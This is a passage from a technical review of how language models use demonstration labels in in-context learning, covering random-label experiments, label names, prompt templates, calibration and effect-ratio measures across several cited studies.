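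One right label and one wrong label together have a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 under either mapping, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under no rule. After eight such pairs, the weight of each mapping has shrunk relative to no rule by a factor of (0.16/0.25)⁸, or about 0.028. The weights are now 0.56, 0.028 and 1, which correspond to probabilities of 35%, 2% and 63%. For "Amazing.",

P(Positive) = 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.63 ≈ 0.60

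The answer is still "Positive", so accuracy is the same as with gold labels, but confidence has fallen from 0.80 to 0.60. Two other measures pick this up. Log likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, averaged over queries, and higher is better. Here it falls from −0.22 to −0.51. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the labels:

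entropy = −Σ p(y) log p(y), summed over the labels y

It rises from 0.50 to 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two labels.

With 32 right and 32 wrong labels, the probability of "Positive" would be 0.500004. An ideal reasoner would still answer correctly, but the slightest preference for the word "Negative" would change a real model's answer. Accuracy can therefore stay high in short prompts and fall sharply in longer ones.

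### What happened to probabilities in real models

Kossen and colleagues measured accuracy, log likelihood and entropy in ten models from the LLaMa, LLaMa-2 and Falcon families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The nine tasks included classifying film reviews, news topics and hate speech, and several involved comparing two sentences. For each task, they drew 500 random sets of demonstrations. They sampled the random labels from the training data, which preserves the label frequencies on average.

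They also tested every prompt length from no demonstrations up to the models' limit, which was between 13 and 140 examples depending on the task and model. This required no extra computation because a language model outputs a prediction at every position in a text, so a single long prompt gave a prediction at each label based only on the demonstrations before it.

The table shows how much performance dropped for four of the models when random labels replaced gold ones at the longest prompt length. Each cell gives the drop in log likelihood, then the drop in accuracy in percentage points. The standard errors are at most 0.04 for log likelihood and around 2 points for accuracy.

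| Task | LLaMa-2 7B | LLaMa-2 70B | Falcon 7B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.42 / 28.4 | 0.51 / 34.8 | 0.20 / 6.8 | 0.34 / 20.2 |
| Subjective or objective | 0.39 / 39.8 | 0.53 / 29.8 | 0.19 / 14.4 | 0.35 / 22.2 |
| Financial news | 0.57 / 30.4 | 0.57 / 27.0 | 0.25 / 24.0 | 0.31 / 10.0 |
| Hate speech | 0.18 / 16.2 | 0.34 / 28.6 | 0.06 / 7.6 | 0.18 / 10.6 |
| News topics | 0.53 / 13.4 | 0.80 / 24.4 | 0.31 / 13.2 | 0.90 / 49.4 |
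| Textual entailment (RTE) | 0.03 / 4.0 | 0.22 / 14.0 | −0.01 / −1.4 | 0.01 / 0.4 |

If the logarithms are natural, a drop of 0.51 in log likelihood means that the typical probability of the correct answer was about 40% lower. Across all ten models, log likelihood almost always fell significantly in cases where gold-label demonstrations beat guessing. The smaller models had difficulty beating guessing on the sentence-pair tasks even with gold labels, which is why the last row has so many small numbers.

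Accuracy also fell by 7 to 49 points in the first five rows, so with long prompts it is enough on its own to show that the labels matter. Probabilities are most useful where accuracy hardly changes. On film reviews, Falcon-7B-Instruct lost only 3.6 points of accuracy (standard error 1.4), but its entropy rose by 0.207 (standard error 0.007), which clearly shows that the labels had an effect.

The researchers also randomised only some of the labels in film-review prompts for LLaMa-2-70B. Log likelihood fell as soon as 20% of the labels were random, while accuracy stayed fairly constant until about 60% were. Confidence clearly fell before accuracy did, but this doesn't mean that accuracy would hold steady with fully random labels. About half of the randomised labels are correct by chance, so roughly 70% of all the labels were still correct at the 60% mark. When every label was random, the model's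 accuracy fell by 35 points.

A fall in log likelihood shows that the pairing of inputs and labels affects the predictions. It doesn't show that the model has learned the right mapping, because a model that only became less certain when given unusual pairs would produce the same fall. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a capable model might detect that the answers in its prompt are random and imitate them. This would be the "no rule" case above and would count as using the labels.

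Cancellation can't explain every flat result, either. *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (2024) had models write hypotheses from labelled examples, then measured how accurate the hypotheses were. Correct, random and fully flipped labels mostly gave results within 3% of each other, and the largest drop from flipping was about 4.5%. Fully flipped labels should all push accuracy in the same direction, so their effects can't cancel, and the models seem to have relied mainly on prior knowledge.

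### Why the 2022 study found so little

Kossen and colleagues give four reasons why Min and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2022. Min and colleagues didn't look at probabilities. They used 16 demonstrations, and the effect of random labels grows with longer prompts. Only one of their models, GPT-3, had more than 20 billion parameters. And on some tasks their models may have been close to guessing, so random labels could not lower accuracy much.

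The point about guessing is well supported, since Min and colleagues' own results include such cases. The point about prompt length is weaker, because the gap didn't grow when they varied the number of demonstrations for two models. Model size fits the trend Pan and colleagues found, but it can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMa-2 7B is barely larger than GPT-J and lost 13 to 40 points on the five tasks with a single text.

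Better pretraining and different scoring methods may each explain part of that difference. Kossen and colleagues used only direct scoring, whereas half of the 2022 results came from channel scoring, which Yoo and colleagues found less sensitive to wrong labels.

In further experiments, a long run of wrong labels did not reverse models' answers as completely as it does in the Bayesian illustration. LLaMa-2-70B came close on film reviews, where it followed the reversed labels only 2 points less accurately than the usual ones, though with less confidence. When the researchers rotated the labels for the four news topics, its accuracy was 51 points lower than with the usual labels. Across models, performance with flipped labels levelled off below performance with the usual ones. Telling the models about the swap in the prompt sometimes helped at first, but the advantage disappeared with more demonstrations.

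The order of the labels also mattered. In one condition, the prompt started with correctly labelled examples and switched to flipped ones. A second condition reversed this order, and a third alternated between the two. Once a prompt contained equal numbers of both, Bayes' rule with fixed weights would give the same odds in all three conditions, but the models' predictions leaned towards whichever mapping came last. Right and wrong labels therefore don't cancel exactly in a real prompt, and a few wrong labels just before the query may do more harm than the same number at the start.

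### Tasks that prior knowledge cannot solve

The clearest way to rule out prior knowledge is to choose a task for which the model has none. Kossen and colleagues built one from the last 151 private messages that two of them had exchanged on Slack, a workplace chat service. They removed 42 low-quality messages, such as bare links and missed-call notices, which left 58 by one author and 51 by the other. The model had to identify who wrote each message. Typical messages, such as "No problem!", give little hint of their author, and no model could have seen these two people's private writing in pretraining.

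Always naming the more frequent author would give the right answer 53% of the time. Every model except Falcon-7B-Instruct did significantly better than guessing, and the LLaMa-2 models improved with size and with more examples. The models must have used the pairing of messages with names, since nothing else in the prompt connects a writing style to a particular author.

Some messages leak their author's identity through a name, since a message that begins by greeting one author was probably written by the other. A model could exploit this without learning anything about style. But swapping the names, or replacing them with "A" and "B", made little difference to accuracy, so the leak can't explain much of the result. A bigger limitation is that all 500 prompts came from the same 109 messages. The experiment shows that models can learn a new mapping of this kind, but it provides little evidence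 of how well they would do with other pairs of authors.

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea on a much larger scale in CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks based on 500 long documents. Experts invented much of the material, including a fictional country's legal system and new programming languages, and took the rest from obscure or very recent sources. GPT-5.1, the best of the ten models tested, solved 23.7% of the tasks. Without the documents, it solved 0.9% of a random sample of 1,000 tasks.

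Removing the context is a cruder test than randomising labels, but this matters less on CL-bench than on film reviews, because a score near zero without the documents means that almost every success depended on something in them. However, a solution must satisfy every item on a checklist that averages more than 16 items, so a model that scores 0.9% without the documents may still have known something relevant.

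Most of these documents contain explicit rules and facts rather than labelled examples. The closest match to learning from demonstrations is a category in which the model must infer laws from data or work within a simulated environment. GPT-5.1 solved 18.1% of those tasks, its lowest score in any category. Models also sometimes neglect their context on this benchmark. Dou and colleagues found that 55% of GPT-5.1's failures involved ignoring relevant information and 62% involved misapplying it; many involved both.

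A researcher can also choose queries whose correct answers contradict prior knowledge. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* tracked the probability of the correct answer as it added examples to the prompt. The probability hardly changed on ordinary images but rose sharply on images that conflict with common knowledge. In a counting task, the probability of many correct answers started near zero and rose substantially with 16 examples. Someone who tested only the ordinary images might have concluded that the models ignored the examples.

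### Demonstrations that resemble the query

Random labels lower accuracy much more when the demonstrations are similar to the query. *Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-J with channel scoring on three sets of customer reviews. Gold and random labels gave similar results when the demonstrations were chosen at random, but random labels did significantly worse when the demonstrations were the training examples most similar to each query.

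They then put the query itself among the demonstrations. GPT-J repeated that demonstration's label 90.8% of the time when it was correct and 73.9% when it was wrong. For the larger GPT-NeoX, the figures were 94.2% and 81.7%. The wrong-label figures are more informative, because prior knowledge would usually lead to the correct label anyway.

GPT-J's results on one of the datasets are the strongest evidence that a model can reach nearly equal accuracy with gold and random labels without ignoring the labels. With 16 randomly chosen demonstrations, it scored 84.4% with gold labels and 82.3% with random ones, a gap of about 2 points. But with the same scoring method, it followed a wrong label nearly three quarters of the time when that label was attached to the right text. If that label had been chosen by a coin flip, GPT-J would have been correct only about 58% of the time.

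The difference arises partly because right and wrong labels can offset each other when all 16 reviews are about equally relevant to the query, but nothing offsets a wrong label on a review that is far more relevant than the rest. Lyu and colleagues call the model's tendency to follow the label on such a review the copying effect.

The effect may also explain why randomly labelled copies of the query worked so badly as demonstrations in the 2022 study. Min and colleagues suspected that the model treated the repeated text as a separator. But a model that copies labels from matching examples would also do badly, because the copies have contradictory labels.

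Margatina, Schick and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, found the same pattern with similar examples rather than exact copies. Random labels significantly lowered performance on almost every dataset they tested, although they had hoped that similar demonstrations would work without correct labels and so save the cost of labelling. The exception was RTE, a textual entailment task. Two sentence pairs can be about the same subject and still have different answers, so a similar example may help little there even with its correct label.

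A model does not always copy the label of an example identical to the query. When Kossen and colleagues added one exact copy of the query to a ten-example prompt, accuracy improved for flipped and arbitrary labels but stayed below 100%. With four identically labelled copies, accuracy reached 100% for every kind of label. A single matching label evidently influences the prediction but can be outweighed by other factors.

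One such consideration is whether the model has already learned the task. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with up to 40 billion parameters. They judged whether a model had recognised a task by decoding its internal states at the label positions and checking how highly a word for the task, such as "capital" for country-capital pairs, ranked. They then included the query in the prompt with a wrong label.

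On tasks that the models recognised, smaller models tended to copy the wrong label, while larger ones tended to rely on what they had learned in training. On tasks that they didn't recognise, the models copied the wrong label more often as size increased, and the largest did so almost every time.

When no demonstration resembled the query, correct labels made little difference. On tasks the models recognised, they could answer from prior knowledge. On tasks they didn't recognise, they mostly repeated the label of the first demonstration, regardless of the query. A small gap between gold and random labels could therefore mean either that a model knows the task well or that it has failed to grasp it, and telling which requires looking at the scores themselves.

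To test whether labels matter in a system that retrieves similar examples, a researcher should therefore randomise the labels of the retrieved examples, not of a random set. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* does this with its relabelled political texts and checks whether the answers move towards the new labels. A shift in the predicted direction is stronger evidence that labels matter than a lower score, which could also come from general confusion.

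### Long prompts and worked reasoning

Demonstrations for mathematics and logic problems often include the reasoning that leads to each answer. Earlier studies found that errors in such demonstrations did little harm. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds for longer prompts. They kept the correct reasoning in each demonstration but changed its final answer, and tested models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

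With four or five demonstrations, the wrong answers made almost no difference to accuracy. With 40, they cut it by nearly half on school mathematics problems and questions about dates. Accuracy fell most on a task with only two answers, deciding whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips. For this task, the researchers had consistently swapped "yes" and "no", and even an 8-billion-parameter model began to give the swapped answers.

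These wrong answers differ from random labels, and the demonstrations also contradicted themselves, since the reasoning led to one answer and the text gave another. Still, a researcher who stopped at five demonstrations would have wrongly concluded that the models ignored the answers.

Models trained to reason at length before answering also use long prompts. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, gave models up to 128 demonstrations with worked solutions. On reasoning tasks, ordinary models became unstable and often got worse with more demonstrations, while reasoning models such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 improved. On geometry problems, Qwen3-14B scored 66.2% with 16 demonstrations and 73.1% with 128, but only 65.8% with the same 128 when its reasoning mode was off. The gains show that these models use the worked examples, but not whether they need the final answers in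 those examples to be correct.

On a task of sorting banking queries into categories, demonstrations similar to the test question worked better than dissimilar ones. But on mathematics and a detective-story task, similar demonstrations did worse than dissimilar or unselected ones. Chung and colleagues explain that problems that look alike can need different methods, so copying from the closest example can lead a model to a wrong answer even when every label is correct.

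Reasoning doesn't always help a model learn from examples. In the tests on images that conflict with common knowledge, switching on the reasoning mode of Qwen3-VL or Gemma-4 did not consistently improve results.

Reasoning also makes log likelihood harder to use. A reasoning model writes a long passage before its answer, and that passage may already have determined the label. The label's probability at that point can then be close to 1 even if the demonstrations left the answer uncertain. A practical alternative is to run each prompt many times and record how often each answer comes up. If random labels reduce "Positive" from 98 answers in 100 to 70, the most common answer is still the same, but the labels have clearly had an effect.

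## Label names, answer options and prompt templates

Before running a random-label comparison, a researcher has to choose label names, an answer format and a prompt template. These choices often affect the difference between the gold-label and random-label scores, even though they are the same in both prompts, because they affect how well a model can do without a correct mapping from inputs to labels.

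### What the label names give away

In the film-review prompt with random labels, the words "Positive" and "Negative" still show that the task is about sentiment, even though "Subpar acting." is labeled "Positive". If the researcher uses "A" and "B" instead, nothing in the prompt shows whether the letters stand for good and bad reviews, long and short ones, or reviews of the acting and reviews of the plot.

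Suppose a model classifies 90% of reviews correctly once it recognises the task, even if the labels in its prompt are wrong. It can also learn a consistent mapping to new labels well enough to score 90%. With "Positive" and "Negative", it scores 90% whether the labels are gold or random, so the gap is zero. With "A" and "B", it scores 90% when the letters are consistent and 50% when they are random, a gap of 40 points. The gap changes even though the model's ability to learn from its prompt is the same in both experiments.

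Many real label names only partly convey what the labels mean. Most people know roughly what "protest" and "rally" mean, but only a dataset's definitions specify the boundary between them. An average gap over many datasets therefore mixes cases where the names convey nearly all of the labels' meaning with cases where they convey little.

### Symbols that are not quite neutral

Replacing the names with symbols removes most of this help, but symbols have associations too. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Yoo and colleagues replaced the label names in eight classification datasets with letters, numbers or random tokens from the model's vocabulary, using each substitute consistently for one class. They left out "0" because it suggests "nothing". All three kinds of substitute did better than random labels, so the models were picking up the mapping. Letters and numbers did better than random tokens,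 perhaps because random words bring in unrelated meanings.

Because a model may already associate a symbol such as "0" with bad reviews, Pan and colleagues drew a new assignment of symbols for every prompt. Suppose a model scores 80% when "0" stands for bad reviews and 60% when it stands for good ones. A study with one fixed assignment would report 80% or 60%, depending on an arbitrary choice. With a new assignment for each prompt, the model would average about 70%, because the association would help about as often as it hurt.

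Reassigning the symbols to different classes doesn't correct for a model's bias toward one symbol. On a balanced two-class task, a model that always answers "0" scores 50% under either assignment, which looks like a failure to learn the mapping.

### Models that give every query the same label

Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, studied this failure, in which a model gives the same label to nearly every query. They tested three diffusion language models, which start with blanks in place of the answer and fill them in over several rounds, and two ordinary models that write from left to right, Llama-3 and Qwen3.5. All five had 8 or 9 billion parameters. The demonstrations were correctly labeled, with nearly equal numbers of each label, and the researchers varied the two words used as labels.

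Ten of the 20 word pairs used the same film reviews, so only the label words changed. With eight demonstrations, the diffusion model LLaDA answered "strong" for 49% of queries when good reviews were labelled "strong" and bad ones "weak". When the labels were "fast" and "slow", it answered "fast" for every query. The worst pair was "circle" and "square", where at least 80% of the answers were "circle" in 170 of 172 conditions with four or more demonstrations. "Strong" and "weak" was the only pair that all five models handled well.

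Despite the paper's title, the problem also occurs in models other than diffusion models. With eight demonstrations in alternating order, Llama-3 collapsed on 13 of the 18 pairs for which its answers were readable, and Qwen3.5 on 7 of 20. The problem also occurs in tasks with more than two labels. When the researchers labelled four news topics "north", "south", "east" and "west", three of the diffusion models they tested answered "west" to most queries in every condition with at least 12 demonstrations.

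A collapsed model scores about 50% on a balanced two-class test with either gold or random labels. The gold-random gap is therefore about zero, but this is weak evidence about whether the model can use the mapping. In most of Guo and Yuan's collapsed conditions, the model could still distinguish between the queries. Centring the scores, which removes a constant preference for one label, restored accuracy in 36 of 45 collapsed conditions with eight demonstrations.

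In 33 of the 45 combinations of model and word pair that collapsed, the model collapsed toward the word it already preferred with no demonstrations. Word frequency in ordinary text didn't predict the direction. Among pairs with clearly different frequencies, the model favoured the more common word in 7 of 14 cases.

Guo and Yuan's ranking of good and bad word pairs may not carry over to other prompts, because they used one template and one fixed pool of demonstrations per pair. In many of their prompts the two labels strictly alternated, an order that also badly hurt performance in Liu's experiments. When the labels were "positive" and "negative", four of the five models leaned heavily towards "positive", and Llama-3's accuracy was close to 50%. That is strangely low for ordinary film reviews, since *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* reports over 90% on such reviews for the closely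 related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with no demonstrations. It is safer to check how often a model gives each label in one's own prompts than to rely on the ranking.

Label words can also cause scoring errors. LLaDA's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits "ancient" into "an" and "cient". In one condition the model answered "ancient" to all 200 queries, but a parser that compared only the first token recorded none of these answers. Guo and Yuan found the mistake by matching whole words. An evaluation that scores only the first token of each label needs label words that are single tokens, or at least begin with different tokens.

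### When the right answer is already in the prompt

When a task has few possible labels, the query's correct label probably appears among the demonstrations. With four equally common labels and five demonstrations, the chance is 1 − (3/4)⁵, or 76%. With two labels it is 97%, and with 100 labels about 5%.

Random-label demonstrations still show the model the valid label words, which matters most when it writes its answer freely instead of choosing from a fixed list. In a sentiment task with four labels, a model given no demonstrations may write "great" or "five stars", which are not among the labels, and score zero. If the prompt includes demonstrations with random labels, the model can copy one of the four valid words and be right a quarter of the time without understanding the task. Part of the gain over a zero-shot prompt can therefore come from supplying the words.

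In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with an excluded condition, in which they chose only demonstrations whose answer differed from the query's. They used 34 tasks that should require producing an answer rather than copying it, such as naming a country's capital. Some of these tasks had very few possible answers. For example, only four instruments occurred in the task of naming the instrument a musician plays.

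With five demonstrations, the average score of a standard model with a billion parameters fell from 20.6% to 15.1%. Its score on three tasks that involve whole passages (news topics, sentiment and commonsense questions) fell from 39.2% to 4.7%. Its translation score stayed at 4.3%, as expected if translations seldom repeat within a prompt. The researchers concluded that part of the ordinary score came from copying answers in the prompt.

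They also trained a second model without giving it credit for words it could have predicted by copying an earlier passage. Its average rose from 19.5% to 22.1% when they excluded the right answer. Excluding an answer shouldn't make a task easier, but the training may have made the model less likely to repeat words, which would lower its score when the right answer has already appeared.

When there are only two labels, exclusion also has the serious side effect of leaving only the wrong one in the prompt. If the query is a positive review, for example, every demonstration must be negative. Liu found that models almost never give a label that is missing from such a prompt. At least for sentiment, the standard model's collapse on passage-level tasks may be partly due to the missing label rather than to losing the chance to copy.

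A model could also learn the opposite shortcut, which is to rule out answers it has already seen. In a two-label task with exclusion, the missing label is always right. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of elimination as one possible source of gains from demonstrations. In the paper's main task, a model has to work out how a set of fruits is arranged on a grid and name the fruit two steps to the right of another. A plain four-by-four grid allows only eight such moves, and the prompt gives the answers to six, so a model that kept track of the used answers would have two left to choose from.

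Exclusion therefore suits tasks with many possible answers. With two or four labels, it is better to show every label equally often, so that a label's presence or absence gives no clue to the answer.

### Multiple-choice questions

In multiple-choice tasks, the options change with every question. For example, "What creates a valley?" has the options feet, rock, water and sand. An evaluator can randomise the answer in at least three ways, each with a different effect.

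The researcher can draw the random label from the question's own options. With four options, a quarter of the answers stay correct and the rest become false, some more absurdly than others. "Sand" is a plausible mistake and "feet" is not, so the damage depends on how plausible the question's writer made the wrong options.

Shuffling the answers between questions disrupts more of the demonstration. For example, "What creates a valley?" might be paired with "Screws", which isn't among its options. The demonstration then no longer shows that the answer comes from the list of options, or even that it relates to the question.

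The cleanest random-label baseline for multiple choice lists the options as A to D and randomises the answer letter in each demonstration, which keeps the label set and layout unchanged. But the letters have no stable meaning, since C may be right for one question and A for the next. Even with gold letters, the demonstrations can teach only a general rule such as "choose the true option", which a model has probably followed many times in pretraining. A model that responds readily to labels in other tasks should therefore still show only a small gap between gold and random letters. So, compared with the drop in classification, the small average drop in multiple choice in 2022 is weaker evidence that labels matter little.

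### Open-ended answers

Translation, summarising and transcription have no short list of answers from which to draw random labels. A random string of words would disrupt the output's language, length and style as well as its pairing with the input. Shuffling existing outputs among the demonstrations keeps those features but may hide the task. If a French word for "address" is paired with "livestock" and the word for "mud" with "can", a reader can see that French words go with English ones, but not that the task is translation.

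*When Demonstrations Fail* shows the difference within one experiment. It tests six models that process audio on transcribing speech, recognising a speaker's emotion or gender, and answering questions about sounds. The models also had to follow a format, such as capitals or JSON, a standard layout for structured data. One demonstration raised BLSP-Emo's compliance with the required format from 67% to 98%, even though written instructions already described the format. Demonstrations did little for the models' performance on the tasks themselves.

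In the shuffling test, the prompts contained only audio clips and mismatched answers, with no written instructions. Transcription got worse, but format compliance and emotion recognition did not.

A clip followed by "ANGRY" shows that the task is to name an emotion, even if the speaker sounds cheerful. A clip followed by the transcript of a different clip could be an example of transcription, but it could just as easily be a reply or a caption. Shuffling the transcripts therefore removed the evidence of what the task was, as well as the match between each clip and its words. Blocking the models' attention to either the demonstration audio or the transcripts made transcription much worse.

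The prompts lacked instructions, so the test can't establish that the models learn the mapping for transcription and ignore it for emotion. Running the same test with "Transcribe the speech" in the prompt would separate the two explanations. If transcription then stayed accurate, the shuffled answers had mainly kept the models from recognizing the task. If it still got worse, the wrong transcripts hurt accuracy in some other way, perhaps by making the models less likely to follow the audio.

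### Names, definitions and examples in an annotation audit

Social scientists often have a model sort texts using a codebook, a list of categories with a written definition of each. A correct answer could come from the definition, from what the category's name suggests or from labelled examples in the prompt. Mishra and colleagues made these sources disagree to see which one the answers matched. Their three datasets, which had 5, 12 and 49 categories in use, contained reports of protests and political violence and sentences from party manifestos.

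They first used prompts without examples and attached every definition to a different category name. The definition of a rally might appear under "march", so a model that applied the codebook as written would call a rally a march. The table shows Mistral-7B's results, averaged over ten rearrangements.

| Texts | Followed the moved definition | Kept the original label | Gave a different label | Gave no valid label |
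|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% |
| Political violence | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% |
| Manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 8.6% |

Mistral rarely followed the moved definitions. On protests, it mostly gave the label suggested by the name alone. On the other two datasets, most of its answers matched neither the definition nor the original label, so the conflict seems to have disrupted its answers more than it revealed a clear preference. The larger Llama-3.3-70B did only somewhat better. In a smaller test with one rearrangement, it followed the definitions for about a quarter of the protest and violence reports and for none of the manifesto sentences.

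Training on thousands of labelled texts didn't fix this. Mishra and colleagues trained Mistral and the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 on each dataset, and accuracy with the normal codebook improved every time. But the models' tendency to keep the original labels when the definitions were moved also rose, by 5 to 29 percentage points. Their tendency to follow the definitions rose reliably in only one of the six cases, by 2 points.

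The next experiments added the training texts most similar to each query, with their labels. They measured performance by weighted F1, which averages the categories' F1 scores, weighted by how common each category is. Adding similar texts raised Mistral's score from 54.8 to 77.4 on political violence and from 40.4 to 55.1 on manifestos, but by only about 2 points on protests. Randomly chosen examples did worse than similar ones in every comparison.

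Much of this gain was available without a language model. Choosing the most common label among the retrieved examples, known as nearest-neighbour classification, recovered 74 to 75% of Mistral's gain on manifestos and 88 to 93% on political violence. The researchers left out protests because the gain there was too small to give a stable percentage. On average, 76% of the examples retrieved for a violence report had the same label, so a vote among them was a good guess.

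Those percentages are for Mistral only. The same calculation with the paper's scores for Llama-3.3-70B gives about 35 to 49% on manifestos and 55% on political violence, so the larger model itself contributed more. A model was most useful when the examples disagreed. For manifesto sentences where the two leading labels had almost equal support, Mistral was right 48% of the time and the vote 29%. When all the examples had the same label, the vote was right 94% of the time and Mistral 83%.

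The researchers tested whether the example labels influenced the models by swapping two categories, such as "assassination" and "terrorism", in the retrieved examples and leaving the texts unchanged. They then counted how many of the documents that the model had put in one of the two categories moved to the other. The table gives the results with the swapped examples alone and with the original codebook added.

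| Texts | Mistral-7B, examples only | Mistral-7B, with codebook | Llama-3.3-70B, examples only | Llama-3.3-70B, with codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests | 64% | 44% | 69% | 20% |
| Political violence | 70% | 65% | 89% | 79% |
| Manifestos | 45% | 26% | 71% | 9% |

The labels clearly had a strong influence. Adding the codebook offset the swap almost completely for the larger model on manifestos, but hardly at all on political violence. The codebook also gave the models a list of valid labels, so the definitions may not account for its entire effect.

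The models could adopt an unusual mapping if the definitions and examples both followed it. When the researchers swapped two definitions but left the examples unchanged, Mistral scored 37.0 on political violence, marked by the new definitions. Relabelling the examples to match raised the score to 73.9, close to its normal 77.4.

To isolate the effect of the category names, the researchers also replaced the familiar names with neutral identifiers while the definitions and examples still disagreed. On protests, Mistral's score under the new definitions rose from 22.1 to 48.0 and Llama-3.3-70B's from 27.9 to 45.4. On political violence, the scores rose by only about 3 points. Evidently, words like "protest" and "rally" had led the models to apply their usual meanings, whereas the examples had more influence on the violence reports. The effect of label names therefore has to be measured for each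 dataset.

### Short and wordy templates

A template can give away the task in the same way as a label name. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* compares three templates of increasing length. For the query "Amazing.", they look roughly like this:

```
Minimal:   Amazing.

Manual:    Review: Amazing.
           Sentiment:

Verbose:   Question: Is the following review positive or negative?
           Amazing.
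           Answer:
```

As the template wording became more explicit, the models' accuracy depended less on whether the demonstration labels were correct, and accuracy with gold labels didn't fall. This is probably because, with the minimal template, only the demonstrations show what the task is and which answers are allowed. The verbose template states both next to the query, so the model can still answer when the demonstration labels are wrong.

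A smaller gap with a wordy template therefore shows that the model relies less on the examples, not that it has become worse at learning from them. Tests of whether a model can pick up a mapping should use a template that doesn't describe the task. If the goal is a system that tolerates labelling mistakes, the template should describe the task as fully as possible.

Even templates with the same name can differ. Yoo and colleagues used the minimal template from Min and colleagues (2022), but omitted the prefix "sentence1:" that the earlier study had put before the inputs of one paraphrase dataset. They also didn't adjust scores for the length of the label names. Summaries of the two studies rarely mention these details, though either could change a result by a few points.

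### Why channel scoring and calibration reduce the effect of wrong labels

Channel scoring, which compares how probable the review is after each label, also made the models in that paper less sensitive to wrong labels. Yoo and colleagues suggest that a model's predictions over longer text depend more on pretraining than on the prompt. After "The plot goes", the word "nowhere" is fairly predictable whatever label came first, so the label has limited influence on the review's total probability.

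A second reason is probably that a prompt full of "Positive" can make a direct model more likely to answer "Positive". Frequent labels affect a channel model less directly because it never has to produce a label.

Calibration attacks the same problem by estimating the model's preference and removing it. The version that Yoo and colleagues tested comes from *Calibrate Before Use*. The researcher keeps the demonstrations but replaces the query with something that has no content, such as "N/A" or an empty string. A model without a preference would give both labels equal probability. If W₊ and W₋ are the probabilities it actually gives them, the corrected score for a real query x is

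log [P(Positive | x) / P(Negative | x)] − log (W₊ / W₋)

and the prediction is "Positive" if the result is above zero.

Suppose random draws produce 12 "Positive" labels and 4 "Negative" ones, and that this triples the odds of "Positive" for every query. For a mildly negative review, the odds rise from 1 to 2 to 3 to 2, so the model wrongly labels it "Positive". When the input is "N/A", the odds rise from even to 3 to 1. Dividing the review's odds by the "N/A" odds gives 1/2, and the answer is "Negative" again. This correction removes a shift that affects all queries equally, but it can't fix the model's errors on particular kinds of review caused by wrongly labeled examples.

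Calibration made GPT-J and GPT-NeoX less sensitive to wrong labels and generally improved their accuracy, more clearly in GPT-NeoX, the larger model. Yoo and colleagues used the manual template for calibration because calibration sometimes worsened performance with the minimal one.

The method assumes that the model has the same label preference on "N/A" as on a real query, which is often false. Guo and Yuan found that it repaired only 16 of 45 collapsed two-label conditions and 49 of 894 collapsed four-label conditions. Centring the scores on the real test queries repaired 824 of those 894, but it needs a batch of queries at once. Researchers should apply the same correction method to gold-label and random-label results, estimate the correction anew for each prompt, and report the uncorrected scores as well.

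### A space at the end of the prompt

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found a template error in an earlier study by Wen and colleagues on drawing out what base models know. The prompts in that study ended in a single space, right before the model should answer "True" or "False".

A space at the end of a prompt changes which tokens a Llama model is likely to produce next, even though it makes no difference to a person. Llama's tokenizer usually attaches a space to the front of the word that follows, so " Paris" with its space is one token, and the model can produce that token after "The capital of France is". If the prompt already ends in a space, the natural continuation would be "Paris" without one, but training text rarely contains a separate space token followed by a word. It does contain separate spaces followed by numbers, and in the researchers' example the model continued the sentence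 with "1300KM from Spain".

In the True-or-False prompts, most of the likely tokens after the space were also numbers. When the model did predict an answer, it still gave " True" with a leading space a higher probability than "True", which would have put two spaces in a row. The evaluation was comparing two answers to which the model gave low probability in that position, and small differences between improbable tokens are a poor guide to what a model has learned.

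Removing the space improved zero-shot performance slightly and performance with random-label demonstrations by more. Shrivastava and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it is likely due to the format of the demonstrations. In each demonstration, the answer is a single token that includes its leading space and comes directly after the preceding text. The query had an extra space token at that point, so it didn't quite match the demonstrations. This mismatch can't occur in a zero-shot prompt because it has no demonstrations.

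An error present in every condition can therefore still distort a comparison between them. Here, it made random-label demonstrations look less useful than they were. Such an error can also change which label a model favours. Guo and Yuan used a template with a trailing space in an earlier version of their experiments, and the direction of the label bias was different.

Before comparing the labels, researchers can quickly catch most problems of this kind by adding up the probability of all the valid label tokens at the answer position, including versions with and without a leading space. If the total is tiny in one condition and large in another, the template needs fixing before anyone interprets the gap between them.

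## Measuring the label effect: zero-shot, chance and selected prompts

A better template can raise the zero-shot score without changing the scores with gold or random labels. Any measure of the label effect that uses the zero-shot score as its baseline, including both ratios in use, can therefore shift with the choice of template alone.

### Two ratios and one example

The gold-random gap is a difference in points. A gap of 3 points looks small if gold-label demonstrations raised the score by 30 points and large if they raised it by 4. To make tasks comparable, *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* divides the gap by that gain and calls the result the Ground-truth Label Effect Ratio:

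effect ratio = (gold − random) / (gold − zero-shot)

Other researchers report the share of the gap recovered. The "gap" here is the distance from the zero-shot score to the gold-label score, and the share is how much of it random labels cover:

share recovered = (random − zero-shot) / (gold − zero-shot)

The share is one minus the effect ratio, so the two carry the same information.

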